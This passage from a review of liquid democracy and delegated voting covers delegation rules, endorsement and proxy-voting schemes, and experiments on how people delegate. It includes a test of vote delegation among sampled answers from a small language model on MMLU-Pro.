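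Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that people delegate out of trust and seldom because someone confirms their hunch. They give the example of a doctoral student who is likely to get a hard mathematical question wrong but would still choose a professor over an undergraduate as a delegate. They add that most voters set their delegations in advance, before they know what the question is, and so have no hunch to confirm. They estimate that Caragiannis and Micha's assumption doesn't apply to 99% of delegations, but this figure is a guess extrapolated from the German Pirate Party's voting records, which don't show whether voters set their delegations in advance.

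The point about trust holds where delegates' reputations reflect their accuracy. Butterworth and Booth accept that people in a new network may trust charlatans, and expect voters to identify them by reviewing past votes. That works only if the correct answers eventually become known. If they never do, voters can judge a delegate's record only against their own opinions, which brings back the problem that Caragiannis and Micha describe.

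### When delegation is safe in a large crowd

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern et al., 2021) answers the impossibility theorem with a model intended to be more realistic. The model draws each voter's competence at random from the same distribution instead of allowing the worst combination of competences. Anyone can delegate to anyone, and the chance that one voter chooses another depends only on their two competences. This rules out the star, because no one can attract votes by being better known than others who are equally competent.

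They prove that delegation does no harm, with a probability that approaches 1 as the crowd grows, if two conditions hold:

1. The largest weight becomes a vanishing share of all the votes.
2. Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount, r.

The first condition makes the outcome predictable. If nobody has more than C of the n votes, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes is less than √(C/n), which tends to zero as n grows. In a large crowd, that share is therefore almost always within r/2 of its expected value.

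If the average competence before delegation is more than r/2 below one half, a direct vote would almost always be wrong, so delegation can hardly make the result worse. Otherwise, adding r lifts the average to at least r/2 above one half, and the crowd with delegates is almost always right. Delegation helps most when it raises the average from below one half to above it. For example, if the average rises from 0.48 to 0.54, a large crowd goes from almost always wrong to almost always right.

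Halpern and colleagues then show that three delegation rules satisfy both conditions whenever competence varies continuously:

| Rule | How often voters delegate | Whom they choose | Largest weight among n voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | All equally often | A random voter who is more competent | Less than n^δ, for some δ below 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less often if they are more competent | Anyone, at random | In proportion to ln n |
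| General | All equally often | Anyone, but more competent voters are likelier choices | In proportion to ln n |

Under upward delegation, each voter delegates with the same probability, p. To see how the weights grow, we can add the voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. A newcomer who delegates picks someone already there, so her chance of joining a group is proportional to its size. But a fraction 1 − p of newcomers keep their votes and start new groups, which is enough to stop any group from holding a fixed share of the crowd as it grows. Average competence rises because votes only move to better voters. If competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 and half the voters delegate, the average rises from 0.60 to about 0.63.

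Confidence-based delegation requires no knowledge of other voters. People who doubt their own judgement are more likely to delegate, and those who delegate choose someone at random. Because not everyone delegates, each voter receives fewer than one direct delegation on average, so chains of delegations leading to one person tend to die out. Average competence rises because the people who keep their votes tend to be more competent than those who delegate. Suppose half the voters have a competence of 0.7 and delegate 20% of the time, while the other half have a competence of 0.5 and delegate 80% of the time. Those who keep their votes have an average competence of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the whole crowd.

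This works only if weak voters know that they are weak. If the voters at 0.7 doubted themselves and delegated 80% of the time, while those at 0.5 delegated 20% of the time, the average would fall to 0.54.

The general rule requires only that better voters be somewhat more likely to receive a vote, so the number of delegations a voter receives depends on her competence. Halpern and colleagues sort voters into narrow bands of competence and show that delegation chains still die out, so the largest weight grows only with the logarithm of the crowd's size. The improvement in average competence can be slight. If voters in the same two halves, at 0.7 and 0.5, each delegate half the time and are twice as likely to choose a particular voter at 0.7 as one at 0.5, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.617. Any fixed improvement is sufficient in a large enough crowd, because the random variation in the vote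 becomes smaller than the improvement.

### How large the crowd has to be

These guarantees apply to crowds above some unspecified size. Halpern and colleagues' formula for upward delegation shows how slowly the largest weight can shrink as a share of the total. The most competent voter ends up with slightly more than n^p votes on average, which gives her these shares:

| Voters | Share held by the best voter if 50% delegate | If 90% delegate |
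|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 26% |

A direct vote among 101 voters with competences spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 is right about 98% of the time. If half of them delegate to more competent voters, average competence rises, but far fewer people hold the votes and accuracy drops to around 90%. If 90% delegate, the best voter usually decides alone and is right 70% of the time. With 1,001 voters, half of whom delegate, the loss is well under one percentage point. An organiser with a few dozen workers can't rely on this result, even if the workers delegate only to more competent people.

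Small crowds also lose more votes to cycles, in which a chain of delegations leads back to where it started and nobody votes. Upward delegation can't produce a cycle, but the other two rules can. Halpern and colleagues count every vote caught in a cycle as wrong, and show that such votes are a negligible share in a large crowd. In a crowd of 101 who delegate at random half the time, about one of the 101 votes ends up in a cycle. If they delegate 90% of the time, roughly 30 do.

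Practical systems can avoid most of this loss. Brill and colleagues describe default delegations, which take effect only when a voter doesn't vote herself, so a cycle wastes votes only if everybody in it is absent. In one of their examples, three voters who take part in 80%, 30% and 20% of decisions delegate in a circle, and all three are absent only 11% of the time. Brill and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, voters who want to be represented by like-minded people will form such cycles on purpose.

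A larger crowd doesn't help if people tend to delegate to worse voters, because the second condition then fails. Under all three rules, delegation is assumed to favour competent voters, but weak voters who choose delegates by comparing answers tend to favour less competent ones.

### Searching until nobody better is left

Halpern and colleagues' results also require a fixed share of voters to keep their votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) shows what can happen without this condition. In its example, 3,000 voters who are right 52.5% of the time have one vote each, and one voter who is right 73.1% of the time has ten. The votes are proportional to the log-odds weights, so no rule is more accurate than a direct vote, which is right 99.7% of the time.

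Strnad then lets all voters learn how competent the others are. Each voter keeps looking for someone better to delegate to until no better voter is left. All the votes end up with the one strong voter, and the crowd's accuracy falls to 73.1% because delegation discards what the other voters know. Although each is right only 52.5% of the time, 3,000 such voters together know a great deal.

Knowing more about other people can therefore make the outcome worse. Strnad reports a similar 2019 finding by Bloembergen and colleagues for voters who delegate to the most competent person they know. The more people each voter knew, the fewer voters cast votes themselves, and the less often the majority was right.

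A voter who wanted to delegate for the good of the group would need to know much more than who is more competent than she is. According to Strnad, most voters would have to know who is going to vote, how many votes each person will cast and how competent each one is. Everyone else would also have to have finished delegating. She might then find that it is best to give her vote to someone less competent who has too few votes.

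### When competence depends on later news

These models all describe a voter's competence with a single number. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who must choose their delegates before a public announcement and vote after it. For example, an organisation might let its members delegate before an audit report comes out. The report may be accurate or misleading, and some people will be better than others at recognising a misleading one.

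In the model, the announcement is one of two signals, which are equally likely in the examples, and each voter has a separate competence for each signal. Voters err independently once the signal is announced, but their errors are correlated before then because the same signal affects everybody.

The obvious rule, delegating to someone whose two competences have a higher average, can make the crowd less accurate. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, one voter is always right after the first signal and right 40% of the time after the second, an average of 70%. Everyone else is right 60% of the time after either signal. If they all delegate to that voter, the crowd is right 70% of the time. With 101 voters, a direct vote would have been right about 98% of the time, and in a larger crowd almost always.

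That overall loss is no bigger than in an ordinary star whose centre is right 70% of the time, so concentration alone could explain it. The signal affects when the errors occur. After the second signal, the crowd is right only 40% of the time. Gilbert and colleagues show that the loss after this signal can be almost total. If the volatile voter is right 2% of the time after it, her average accuracy is 51%, enough to attract votes from a crowd whose members average 50.5%.

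Average competence can be misleading even when nobody collects many votes. Suppose a large crowd receives one of two equally likely signals. Half the voters are steady, with a 0.7 chance of being correct after either signal. The other half are volatile, with a 0.45 chance after the bad signal and certainty of being correct after the good one, for an average of 0.725. A direct vote is almost always right, because around 57.5% of votes are correct after the bad signal and 85% after the good one. Now let each steady voter delegate to a different volatile voter. Nobody has more than two votes, and average competence has risen slightly, so both of Halpern and colleagues' conditions appear to hold. Yet every remaining voter has only a 0.45 chance of being correct after the bad signal, so the crowd is almost always wrong in that case and is right only half the time overall.

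Delegating to a voter with lower average competence can also be the right choice. In Gilbert and colleagues' other example, half the voters are steady, with a 0.6 chance of being right after either signal. The rest are volatile, with a chance of 0.3 after one signal and 1 after the other. A large crowd voting directly is right only after the second signal, which occurs half the time. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady one, average competence falls from 0.625 to 0.60, but the crowd is almost always right.

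Gilbert and colleagues propose three repairs. The safest is to delegate only to people who are better by a clear margin after both signals. Existing guarantees for competence measured as a single number then apply to each signal separately, provided they still hold when voters choose from only some of the people they approve. But few or no people may qualify if different voters excel after different signals.

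A more permissive rule also accepts people who are much better after one signal and only slightly worse after the other. If too few people are better after both signals, a voter chooses at random between those who are strong after one signal and those who are strong after the other. Suppose "much better" means by at least 0.2 and "slightly worse" means by at most 0.1. If she gives each group an equal chance, her vote gains an average of at least 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after either signal. These margins also rule out cycles. They don't limit how many votes one person can collect, so Gilbert and colleagues need further conditions to guarantee that the majority will be right more often.

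The third repair lets voters exchange messages over several rounds. A vote can then pass through people who are no better than its owner to reach someone who is better after both signals. If only a limited number of people know each voter, no one can accumulate more than a fixed weight, however large the crowd.

Under these rules, voters need to know which of their acquaintances are better after each signal, and by how much, but they don't need to know anyone's exact competence. Gilbert and colleagues assume that something outside the vote, such as a reputation or certification system, supplies this information, and they leave open how to build one. An organiser without an answer key would have to learn two competences for every voter, one of them for an event that may not have happened yet.

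## Endorsements and votes divided among several delegates

Under liquid democracy, a voter hands her whole vote to one person, however much she trusts him. Endorsements let her vouch for several people to different degrees. Divided votes let her do the same, but the shares must add up to one vote.

### Workers who vouch for one another

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *An Endorsement-based Reputation System for Trustworthy Crowdsourcing*, use endorsements to choose workers before a job starts. The scheme sets no limit on who may endorse whom, and each endorsement has a strength between 0 and 1. When workers apply for a job, applicant i gets the score

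score = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ × dⱼᵢ × eⱼ.

Rᵢ is the applicant's average rating on past jobs. For each endorser j, the system multiplies together her average rating Rⱼ, the strength of her endorsement dⱼᵢ, and her expertise in this job eⱼ. If she has done the job before, her expertise is the rating she got for it. Otherwise the system predicts it from the pattern of past ratings, much as a shopping site predicts what a customer will like. The applicants with the highest scores get the work.

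Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and an applicant's average is 0.6. An endorser with a rating of 0.9, an endorsement strength of 0.8 and an expertise of 0.7 raises the applicant's score by 0.50 to 1.10. A worker with a perfect record and no endorsers scores 1.00. Wu and colleagues want endorsements to count this much so that a promising newcomer can get a first job.

After each job, the person who posted it rates the workers. The strength of an endorsement then rises if the endorsed worker has done better than others on the same jobs, and falls if he has done worse. But it can't move from its starting value by more than a tolerance, which reflects how much change the endorser will accept. For example, an endorsement that starts at 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.2 never drops below 0.4.

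The endorser has nothing at stake, because her reputation depends only on the ratings of her own work. Luo, Kanhere and Tan had criticised LinkedIn for the same fault in *SEW-ing a Simple Endorsement Web to Incentivize Trustworthy Participatory Sensing* (2014). Its users can endorse each other's skills freely because they lose nothing if they are wrong.

Their own scheme, for people who send in readings from their phones, gives endorsers a share in the results. Both people have to agree to an endorsement, though either can end it alone. The system divides each endorser's power equally among the people she endorses. The organiser splits a fixed reward according to the quality of each contribution and the contributor's power, including part of what she has borrowed from endorsers. Endorsers get a bonus on top of this reward. In the simplest version, a contributor with 10 points of her own who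 borrows another 10 competes as if she had 15, and her endorsers share a bonus worth a third of her reward. An endorser who backs a poor contributor earns little but keeps her existing power.

Neither design stops workers from endorsing each other for mutual benefit. Suppose ten workers with ratings and expertise of 0.5 all endorse one another at full strength. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, each endorsement adds 0.25, so each worker gains 2.25 from the other nine and scores 2.75. A worker without endorsers can score at most 1.

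Fake accounts have the same effect if new accounts start with any positive reputation. If new accounts start at zero, the cheat must first earn a rating for each one. Luo and colleagues' suggested formula limits the damage better, because borrowed power can at most double a contributor's own. But someone who controls the accounts endorsing him also collects their bonuses.

Wu and colleagues' two-page poster proposes no defence against either trick and reports no experiment. Wu (2015) presented the system again later that year in a conference paper, *EndorTrust*.

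Both schemes also need someone who can judge the finished work. An organiser without an answer key would have to base the ratings on agreement with other workers, and endorsements would then amplify any mistake in those ratings. The 2015 formula treats skill at a job as evidence of skill at judging other people, which may be wrong.

### A vote that moves until it reaches an answer

In the endorsement formula, support adds up without limit. *Propagational Proxy Voting* (Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each voter one vote to divide. She can put part of it on answers and part on other voters, who pass on what they receive in the same proportions as their own vote. This repeats until the whole vote has reached answers. The method extends a model that Ken Suzuki, one of the paper's authors, published in a 2013 book.

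Suppose A keeps 0.6 of her vote on answer X and passes 0.4 to B, while B keeps 0.5 on answer Y and passes 0.5 to A. The organiser writes this as a matrix. Each column shows where a vote goes next and sums to 1:

| To | From A | From B | From X | From Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The ones in the last two columns keep a vote in place once it has reached an answer. Applying the matrix again and again moves the votes as follows:

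| Round | On X | On Y | Still with A | Still with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

X wins by 1.125 to 0.875. The limit also follows from two equations. If a and b are the total amounts that pass through A and B, then a = 1 + 0.5b and b = 1 + 0.4a, so a = 1.875 and b = 1.75. X receives 60% of a, and Y receives half of b. For a large group, the organiser squares the matrix repeatedly, which doubles the number of rounds each time.

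A and B delegate to each other, which would waste both votes under ordinary liquid democracy. Here, each of them puts part of the vote they hold directly on an answer, so the amount left in the loop shrinks towards zero as it passes between them. Votes get stuck only if a group of voters put nothing on any answer and delegate only to one another.

The organiser can also calculate each voter's influence, which is her own vote plus the pieces of other people's votes that reach her, without counting any piece twice if it returns to her. In the example, A has an influence of 1.5 and B has 1.4.

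Sakai and colleagues tried the method with 69 students and 20 proposals from a public budgeting exercise in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The students used sliders to rate proposals, classmates, discussion groups and categories of proposals. The leading proposal received 4.6 votes and the last received 2.3. When the researchers removed the groups and categories and gave each student's whole vote to her highest-rated option, the leader had 15.9 votes and two proposals had none.

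The narrower spread is unsurprising, since a vote for a category was shared equally among its proposals. Because the proposals had no correct ranking, the trial can't show whether dividing votes makes a group more accurate.

### A test on one small language model

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, measured the method's accuracy on repeated answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers, with written reasoning, to each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group acted as one voter and backed its most common answer.

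A group keeps more of its vote the more its eight answers agree. Entropy, scaled to run from 0 to roughly 1, measures the disagreement, and the group keeps a share of its vote equal to 1 minus this figure. A unanimous group keeps its whole vote, a group that splits 5 to 3 keeps 65%, and a group that splits 3, 2, 2 and 1 keeps 27%.

The rest of the vote goes to groups with similar reasoning. A second model converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. At first, similarities between groups were all between 0.88 and 0.99, because all the texts discussed the same question. Subtracting the average for the question widened the range to between −0.68 and 0.64. Each group divides the vote it passes on among the groups with positive similarity to it, in proportion to that similarity.

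| Method | All questions | Questions on which fewer than 12 groups agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 16 groups | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Delegation | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Ceiling (at least one group has the right answer) | 44.7% | 33.9% |

Delegation corrected the majority on 366 questions and overturned a correct majority on 185, a net gain of 181. No weighting of the groups could have helped on the 55% of questions where no group had the right answer.

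The majority vote in this comparison was a weak baseline. Sakai and colleagues counted every tie as wrong, while delegation usually breaks ties. Breaking ties by coin toss would, on average, have gained the same 181 questions if the right answer had been in a two-way tie on 362 questions, or 3% of the total. The majority vote also counted only each group's most common answer and ignored how the group's eight answers had split, which determines the group's confidence. The main comparison includes neither a majority vote over all 128 answers nor a simple vote weighted by confidence, so it doesn't show that delegation itself raised accuracy.

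Giving extra weight to receiving groups of higher quality did not help. Sakai and colleagues tested five ways of setting confidence, each with four quality scores and with no score. No quality score beat similarity alone, and 11 of the 25 combinations did significantly worse. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the scores are unnecessary because an uncertain group soon passes on most of what it receives, and votes settle among groups that reason alike.

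A poor measure of quality can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers had the model estimate whether its own answers were true, the quarter of groups with the highest estimates were right 32% of the time, compared with 35% for all groups and 59% for the quarter whose answers agreed most.

### When delegation overturns a majority

Suppose k groups, camp A, back one answer and m groups, camp B, back another, with k > m and n = k + m. Groups in camp A keep a share α_A of their votes and delegate the rest. A fraction λ_A of the delegated votes goes to camp B, and the remainder goes to other groups in camp A. The corresponding values for camp B are α_B and λ_B.

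For each vote that lands on camp A's answer, its members pass on r_A = (1 − α_A)/α_A votes, and r_Aλ_A of these go to the other camp. If M_A and M_B are the final totals, then

M_A = k − r_Aλ_A M_A + r_Bλ_B M_B.

Camp A ends with the votes it started with, minus those it sent across, plus those it received. At the tipping point both totals are n/2. Substituting this gives Sakai and colleagues' condition for the minority to win:

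n(r_Aλ_A − r_Bλ_B) > k − m.

The majority therefore loses if it readily passes on its votes and sends enough of them to a minority that returns fewer. In the two-voter example, the camps tie at one each, and all the votes passed on go to the other camp. Since r_A is 0.67 and r_B is 1, the left side is negative and A's answer wins.

On one philosophy question in the test, ten groups chose the same wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reasoned in largely unrelated ways, with an average similarity of 0.05, compared with 0.52 among the six and 0.20 between the two camps. The ten kept 29% of their votes on average and sent 53% of the rest to the six, while the six kept 33% and sent 48% of the rest to the ten. The left side of the condition is about 5.4, which exceeds the majority's lead of 4, and the right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1. If the six had sent the ten a little over 52%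 of the votes they didn't keep, the condition would have favoured the majority.

Although the condition treats every group in a camp as identical, it correctly predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions that one of the two largest camps won.

It also shows that no pattern of similarity can overturn a majority whose groups keep at least n/(n + k − m) of their votes, which is two thirds for a majority of 12 to 4. This guarantee protects right and wrong majorities equally, so it is weaker than the do-no-harm property that Kahng and colleagues ask for.

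The condition doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question with seven groups on each side, the groups that were wrong had more internal agreement, so they kept more of their votes and won. A minority of groups that repeat the same mistaken reasoning would also look just like the six groups that were right about philosophy. Like proximity weighting, the method is therefore vulnerable to workers who copy one another.

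### Limiting one delegate's weight

Dividing votes doesn't prevent them from gathering in one place, and a delegate with too much weight replaces many independent judgements with one. The main ways of preventing this need different information:

| Method | What the organiser needs | What each voter supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on weight | A count of each delegate's votes | One delegate |
| Several nominees | The nominations and a list of who is voting | Two or more acceptable delegates |
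| Optimally split votes | Every voter's competence | Nothing beyond an answer |
| Sealed delegation with backups | An encrypted public record and a committee that can open it | A ranked list of delegates and a ballot of her own |

#### Caps

A cap would have helped in the earlier example with ten leaders and 30 followers, where ten weak followers back the one bad leader. If the organiser discards any votes above the cap, the crowd's error rate is:

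| Largest weight allowed | The other 20 followers spread evenly over the good leaders | The other 20 followers all back one good leader |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 1 (equal votes) | 4% | 4% |

The strictest cap does best here because nine of the ten leaders are equally good. When leaders differ in competence, a cap can take weight from the more competent ones. In the group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, limiting everyone to one vote lowers accuracy from 92.7% to 87.7%. An organiser can enforce a cap without knowing anyone's competence, but choosing a good cap requires some idea of how much competence varies.

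Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, reject caps for elections because voters can evade them. If a popular delegate has reached the limit, a voter can ask how he is voting and cast the same ballot herself. The delegate's influence is unchanged, but the official record no longer shows it.

#### Several nominees

Gölz and colleagues instead ask voters to name several people they would trust equally. A planner then picks one nominee for each voter so that the delegate with the most votes has as few as possible.

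They analyse a model in which people join one at a time and either vote or delegate. When each delegator names one person at random from those already there, voting weight builds up as it does under Halpern and colleagues' upward delegation. If half the newcomers delegate, the first person can expect about 113 votes in a group of 10,000 and about 1,130 in a group of a million.

When a voter nominates two delegates, the planner traces each nomination to the person who would finally cast the vote, and picks the person with less weight. A heavy delegate gains a vote only if both nominations lead to heavy delegates. If one nomination in ten leads to a heavy delegate, both do only one time in a hundred. Gölz and colleagues prove that under this rule the largest weight in a group of t people is log₂(ln t) plus an amount that stays bounded as the group grows. Between 10,000 and a million people,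 log₂(ln t) rises only from 3.2 to 3.8.

Their simulations suggest that the advantage remains when voters favour people who already have many nominations, unless this preference is so strong that nearly every voter names the same person twice and leaves the planner no choice. A third nominee adds little. The advantage depends on the planner choosing between the two nominees, because picking one at random left the largest weight about as high as with a single nominee.

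Finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general, but choosing the lighter option came close in the simulations. Splitting each vote between the nominees hardly lowered the largest weight further. Gölz and colleagues prefer whole votes anyway, because each voter then has one representative to hold to account.

The planner neither needs nor uses information about competence. If a voter names one colleague who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 60% of the time, the planner gives her vote to whichever has fewer votes. The method balances voting weight among delegates, but accuracy still depends on voters naming competent delegates.

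#### Optimally split votes

Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, describe a planner who knows every voter's competence p and divides votes to make the group as accurate as possible. Each voter's target is a share of the n votes proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds weight from the first section. Voters whose target is above 1 keep their whole vote. The others keep only their target and divide the rest of their vote among the stronger voters, according to how far each stronger voter is below target.

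In the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the targets are 1.96 votes for each strong member and 0.36 for each weak one. Each weak member therefore keeps 0.36 of a vote and gives 0.32 to each strong member. The group is then right 92.7% of the time. If votes can't be divided, the group is right at most 91.8% of the time, which it achieves when one weak member delegates to a strong one.

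A planner who knew everyone's competence could get the same accuracy by applying the weights directly to the answers. Zhang and Grossi's result shows that delegation can reproduce the best weights if votes are divisible, at least when anyone can delegate to anyone and nobody does worse than chance.

Dividing votes helps less without a planner. If each voter only wants her own vote to reach the most accurate person, all the votes go to the best voter, as they would with whole votes. Dividing votes can improve accuracy only if several voters tie for best. Zhang and Grossi consider seven voters, five of whom tie for best. With whole votes, the other two voters' delegations leave two of the five with two votes each, and those two can outvote the other three. With divided votes, each of the five can have 1.4 votes. If the five are each right 80% of the time, this raises the group's accuracy from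 92.7% to 94.2%. But voters have no reason of their own to choose the even split, because each of the five would serve them equally well.

#### Sealed choices and backup delegates

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) describes a scheme that is meant to keep delegates from accumulating too many votes and to save votes when a delegate is absent. Each voter submits a ranked list of delegates and an optional fallback ballot with her own answer. All choices stay encrypted until voting closes, so voters can't see which delegate is ahead and choose that one. A committee then releases the keys, and anyone can check the count.

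If a voter's first delegate hasn't voted, her vote moves to the next on her list, and her fallback ballot counts if they all fail. If delegations form a loop, one voter in it moves to her next choice. Voters can replace their submissions before the deadline, and no observer can tell whether a replacement changed anything. This makes it harder to buy or force a delegation.

Li and Pournaras tested the design in simulations based on real ballots. They treated the less expert half of each electorate as delegators and the top tenth as possible delegates. Across 20 public budgeting elections, they made the 30% of delegates with the most votes fail:

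| Design | Share of all ballots lost |
|---|---|
| One delegate each | 26% |
| Ranked backups | 17% |
| Ranked backups and a fallback ballot from everyone | 3% |

The last figure is simple arithmetic. Delegates are a tenth of the electorate and 30% of them fail, so only the failed delegates' own ballots, 3% of the total, are lost. Fallback ballots keep the loss at that level even if one delegate is far more popular than the rest.

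Sealing delegators' choices affects how popular the leading delegate becomes. In a simulation of a budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, the leading delegate was the first choice of 14% of delegators when choices were sealed, and of 64% when choices were public and the simulated voters followed the crowd strongly. The size of this effect in a real vote is unknown, because nobody has measured how strongly people follow the crowd when they delegate. Sealing also can't hide a reputation a delegate had before voting began.

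None of this ensures that delegates vote well. Li and Pournaras measured how often a result ranked pairs of projects in the same order as the result with everyone voting. In Aarau, the order matched for 84.7% of pairs when the less expert half of voters abstained, and for 82.5% when that half delegated to people who voted according to their own preferences. The delegates tended to be older than the people they represented and gave few points to some of the projects those people wanted.

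A fallback ballot also removes much of the benefit of delegating, since the voter has to work out her own answer. Backup delegates save that effort, but they protect a vote only if they don't all fail together. Li and Pournaras warn that if several voters delegate to the same language model, one failure or bias affects all their votes.

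## How people delegate in experiments and organisations

Delegated voting improves decisions only if people can tell who is more competent than they are and delegate about as often as they should. Researchers can test both in experiments where they know the right answers. Records from political parties and companies show how people delegate when the outcome matters to them, but researchers can seldom tell from these records whether the decisions were right.

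### When everyone knows who the experts are

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, made the first task easy by telling people who the experts were. Their first experiment, run over Zoom, had 300 participants, mostly students, in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each person a message naming one of the two colours. Everyone knew that an expert's message was right 70% of the time. Each other member's message had its own accuracy, between 50% and 70%, which only that member saw.

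Non-experts could vote or delegate under one set of rules, and vote or abstain under the other. The computer passed each delegated vote to a randomly chosen expert. Abstention is a useful comparison because it also removes weak votes, but without giving anyone else an extra vote.

Mooers and colleagues calculated how often a group would find the prize if its members used each option as well as possible:

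| Rule | Group of 5 | Group of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Non-experts delegate at the best rate | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Non-experts abstain at the best rate | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the experts vote | 70.0% | 78.4% |

The possible gains are small, and delegation brings them only if people use it sparingly. In a group of five, a non-expert should delegate only if her message is less than about 54% reliable, which applies to about 22% of non-experts. In a group of fifteen, 16% of non-experts should delegate. Non-experts can abstain more freely, and the best rate is about 40% in both groups.

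Delegation has to be rare because a few delegations are enough to put one person in charge. In the group of five, two delegations give the expert three of the five votes, so she decides alone. This happens in about a fifth of rounds if each of the four non-experts delegates 22% of the time, and in 69% of rounds if each delegates half the time.

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained at about the right rate. The pattern was the same in the last ten rounds, so experience didn't correct it. In groups of five, even people whose own messages were at least 65% reliable, almost as reliable as the expert's, delegated 37% of the time. When the option was abstention instead, such people abstained only 9% of the time.

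### Judging moving dots

A voter who reads that her message is 55% reliable and the expert's is 70% reliable will naturally compare the two numbers. To check whether this had caused the excess, Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without any percentages. They showed 550 people from Mechanical Turk a cloud of 300 moving dots for one second at a time. Most of the dots moved at random, but 5% (3% in the largest groups) moved together to the left or right. Participants said which direction they thought it was, then chose either between voting and delegating or between voting and abstaining. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20% of each group who had scored best on the latest 40 tasks.

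Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained. The researchers' regressions imply that they delegated on about half of the tasks and abstained on about 30%.

In both experiments, delegation and a plain majority vote usually produced the same decision, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. In the box experiment, none of the differences was statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore drew participants at random from their data, with the choices those people had actually made, and formed new groups from them. They simulated each experiment 100,000 times in this way and looked only at decisions on which the two rules disagreed. The table shows how often the majority vote came out ahead:

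| Experiment | Group size | Simulations in which a majority vote beat delegation | Simulations in which a majority vote beat abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

The simulations reuse the same participants, so they can't make up for a small sample. The box experiment alone is weak evidence against delegation, and most of the evidence comes from the dots. The losses were also modest. In the box groups of five, delegation and the majority disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and in the most typical simulation delegation was right on 46% of those. Delegation therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points over all decisions.

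### Why people delegate too much

Participants in the dot experiment estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts'. On the easier version, they thought on average that they were right 58% of the time, and the true figure was 59%. They guessed 71% for the experts, who were right 63% of the time. On the harder version, they guessed 70% for experts who were right 59% of the time. A score over 40 such tasks has a standard error of almost eight percentage points, so some of the people with the best scores had been lucky. If an organiser names leaders after a short test, people will overestimate those leaders in the same way.

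So much delegation would have been a mistake even if participants had judged the experts correctly. There were four non-experts for every expert, so if half the non-experts delegate, the average expert casts three votes. But by the log-odds formula, an expert who is right 63% of the time should have only about 1.6 times the weight of a non-expert who is right 58% of the time.

Mooers and colleagues found that people delegated more than they abstained even after accounting for participants' beliefs, so overrating the experts doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that people overlook the downside of concentrating votes. A voter may forget that an expert with five votes still has only one opinion. She may also compare herself with the expert alone, as if nobody else were voting or delegating. In a group of two, delegating to the better voter would always be right. Deciding whether to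 abstain makes her think about everyone who will still vote.

Alternatively, people may delegate to offset too many votes from badly informed members. If so, they should have delegated less after seeing that many others had delegated. Participants in the box experiment learned after each round how many people had delegated, but this hardly affected what they did next.

### When people choose among acquaintances

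In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) tested whether people recognise competence for themselves, which experiments can't show when strangers read a list of experts. They used six groups whose members already knew one another, with 168 people in total and an average of 28 per group. The paper is the journal version of Halpern and colleagues' work on when delegation is safe in a large crowd, with experiments added.

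Participants were given sets of yes-or-no questions on various topics. For each topic, they chose before seeing the questions whether to answer them or delegate the whole set to another member. Those who delegated answered the same questions later, so the researchers could estimate everyone's competence and count each vote with and without delegation. The experiments produced 62 networks of delegations and more than 11,000 answers.

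Less competent members were more likely to delegate, and more competent members were more likely to receive votes. Two of Halpern and colleagues' delegation rules assume behaviour of this kind, and in the theory average competence cannot rise without it. The result also supports Butterworth and Booth's reply to the objection that misinformed voters will choose misinformed delegates, because these participants had to choose delegates based on what they knew about one another.

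Berinsky and colleagues also report that votes did not concentrate enough to violate the conditions of their theorems. This is encouraging, but their groups had about 28 members, so we can't tell whether one delegate would keep a fixed share of the votes as groups grew into the thousands.

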